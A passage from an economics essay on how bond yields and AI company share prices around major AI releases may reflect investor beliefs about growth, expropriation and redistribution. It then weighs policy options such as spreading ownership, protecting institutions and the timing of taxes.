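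Evidence from AI releases also complicates the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In a standard economic model, this would mean investors had become less optimistic about growth or less worried about extinction.

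Other explanations fit the same data. AI might enrich people who own risky assets while the households that buy safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Or the gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income and put some of it into bonds. Both would be consistent with investors expecting property rights to survive and little redistribution, but the bond data cannot show that investors expect this. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), according to Andrews and Farboodi, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

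Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields fall because faster growth makes government debt safer. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, federal revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue by more than spending, unless Congress used the gains to cut taxes. On this view, bondholders are betting that the government will keep collecting taxes and honouring its debts.

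Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that a government might "nationalize and expropriate" a company that built transformative AI. Suppose an AI company would be worth $10 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, investors would value it at $1 trillion if they saw a 10 percent chance of success and no danger of seizure, or if they saw a 40 percent chance of success but expected the government to seize three quarters of its value. A low price could therefore reflect doubt about AI or fear of expropriation. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of future profits, and the companies that succeed may not be listed yet.

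High AI share prices might reflect fear of losing work. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) presents a model that AI agents developed from a human outline. In its main example, a breakthrough raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25 percent less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. Investors therefore pay extra for AI shares as insurance. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is 1 percent, AI shares cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do.

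This insurance is incomplete because ordinary investors cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that do not exist yet. It also pays out only if no new ruler seizes the AI companies.

### What a country can do that a saver cannot

A saver can do little to change the odds of a break, but a country can. Suppose people without assets would rate their lives at 100 if voters shared the wealth generously, 30 if owners kept nearly all of it and 10 after a break. Giving every citizen shares now might raise the 30 to 60, which would add 3 points to the average rating at the probabilities used above. Better protection of elections, courts and the control of armed machines would add 0.9 points for each percentage point of probability it moved from a break to generous sharing.

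| Chance of a break | Chance of little sharing | Gain from spreading ownership | Gain from making a break 1 point less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 10% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 45% | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Someone who thinks a break in the political order is likely should therefore care most about protecting institutions, because new rulers could cancel the citizens' shares. Someone who expects the order to survive but doubts that voters will overcome the owners has a much stronger reason to spread ownership. The example leaves out any effect of spreading ownership on the chance of a break.

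People who are confident that voters will keep their power have the strongest case for waiting. Chen notes that explosive growth would make even very wasteful transfers affordable. In an economy 100 times larger, the state could take 10 percent of output, waste nine tenths of it and still hand out as much as the whole economy produces today.

But if voters wait, they may lose the ability to collect the tax. Suppose a tax introduced now would eventually raise $3 trillion a year, while waiting would let the economy grow enough for a later tax to raise $5 trillion. If the early tax were sure to last, waiting would be better only if the chance of introducing the later one were above 60 percent. The threshold would be lower if the early tax might not last.

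Early action could also reduce the pressure on individuals to save. In Maresca's model, the race to accumulate wealth disappears when the government gives every household an AI worker that exactly replaces its own labour. The owners of AI companies might also benefit from giving the public a stake early, because doing so could reduce opposition to AI. In Chen's model, people who cannot insure themselves against losing their livelihoods may rationally try to block AI even when it would probably make them better off, although according to the preface this result holds only if the model leaves out extinction.
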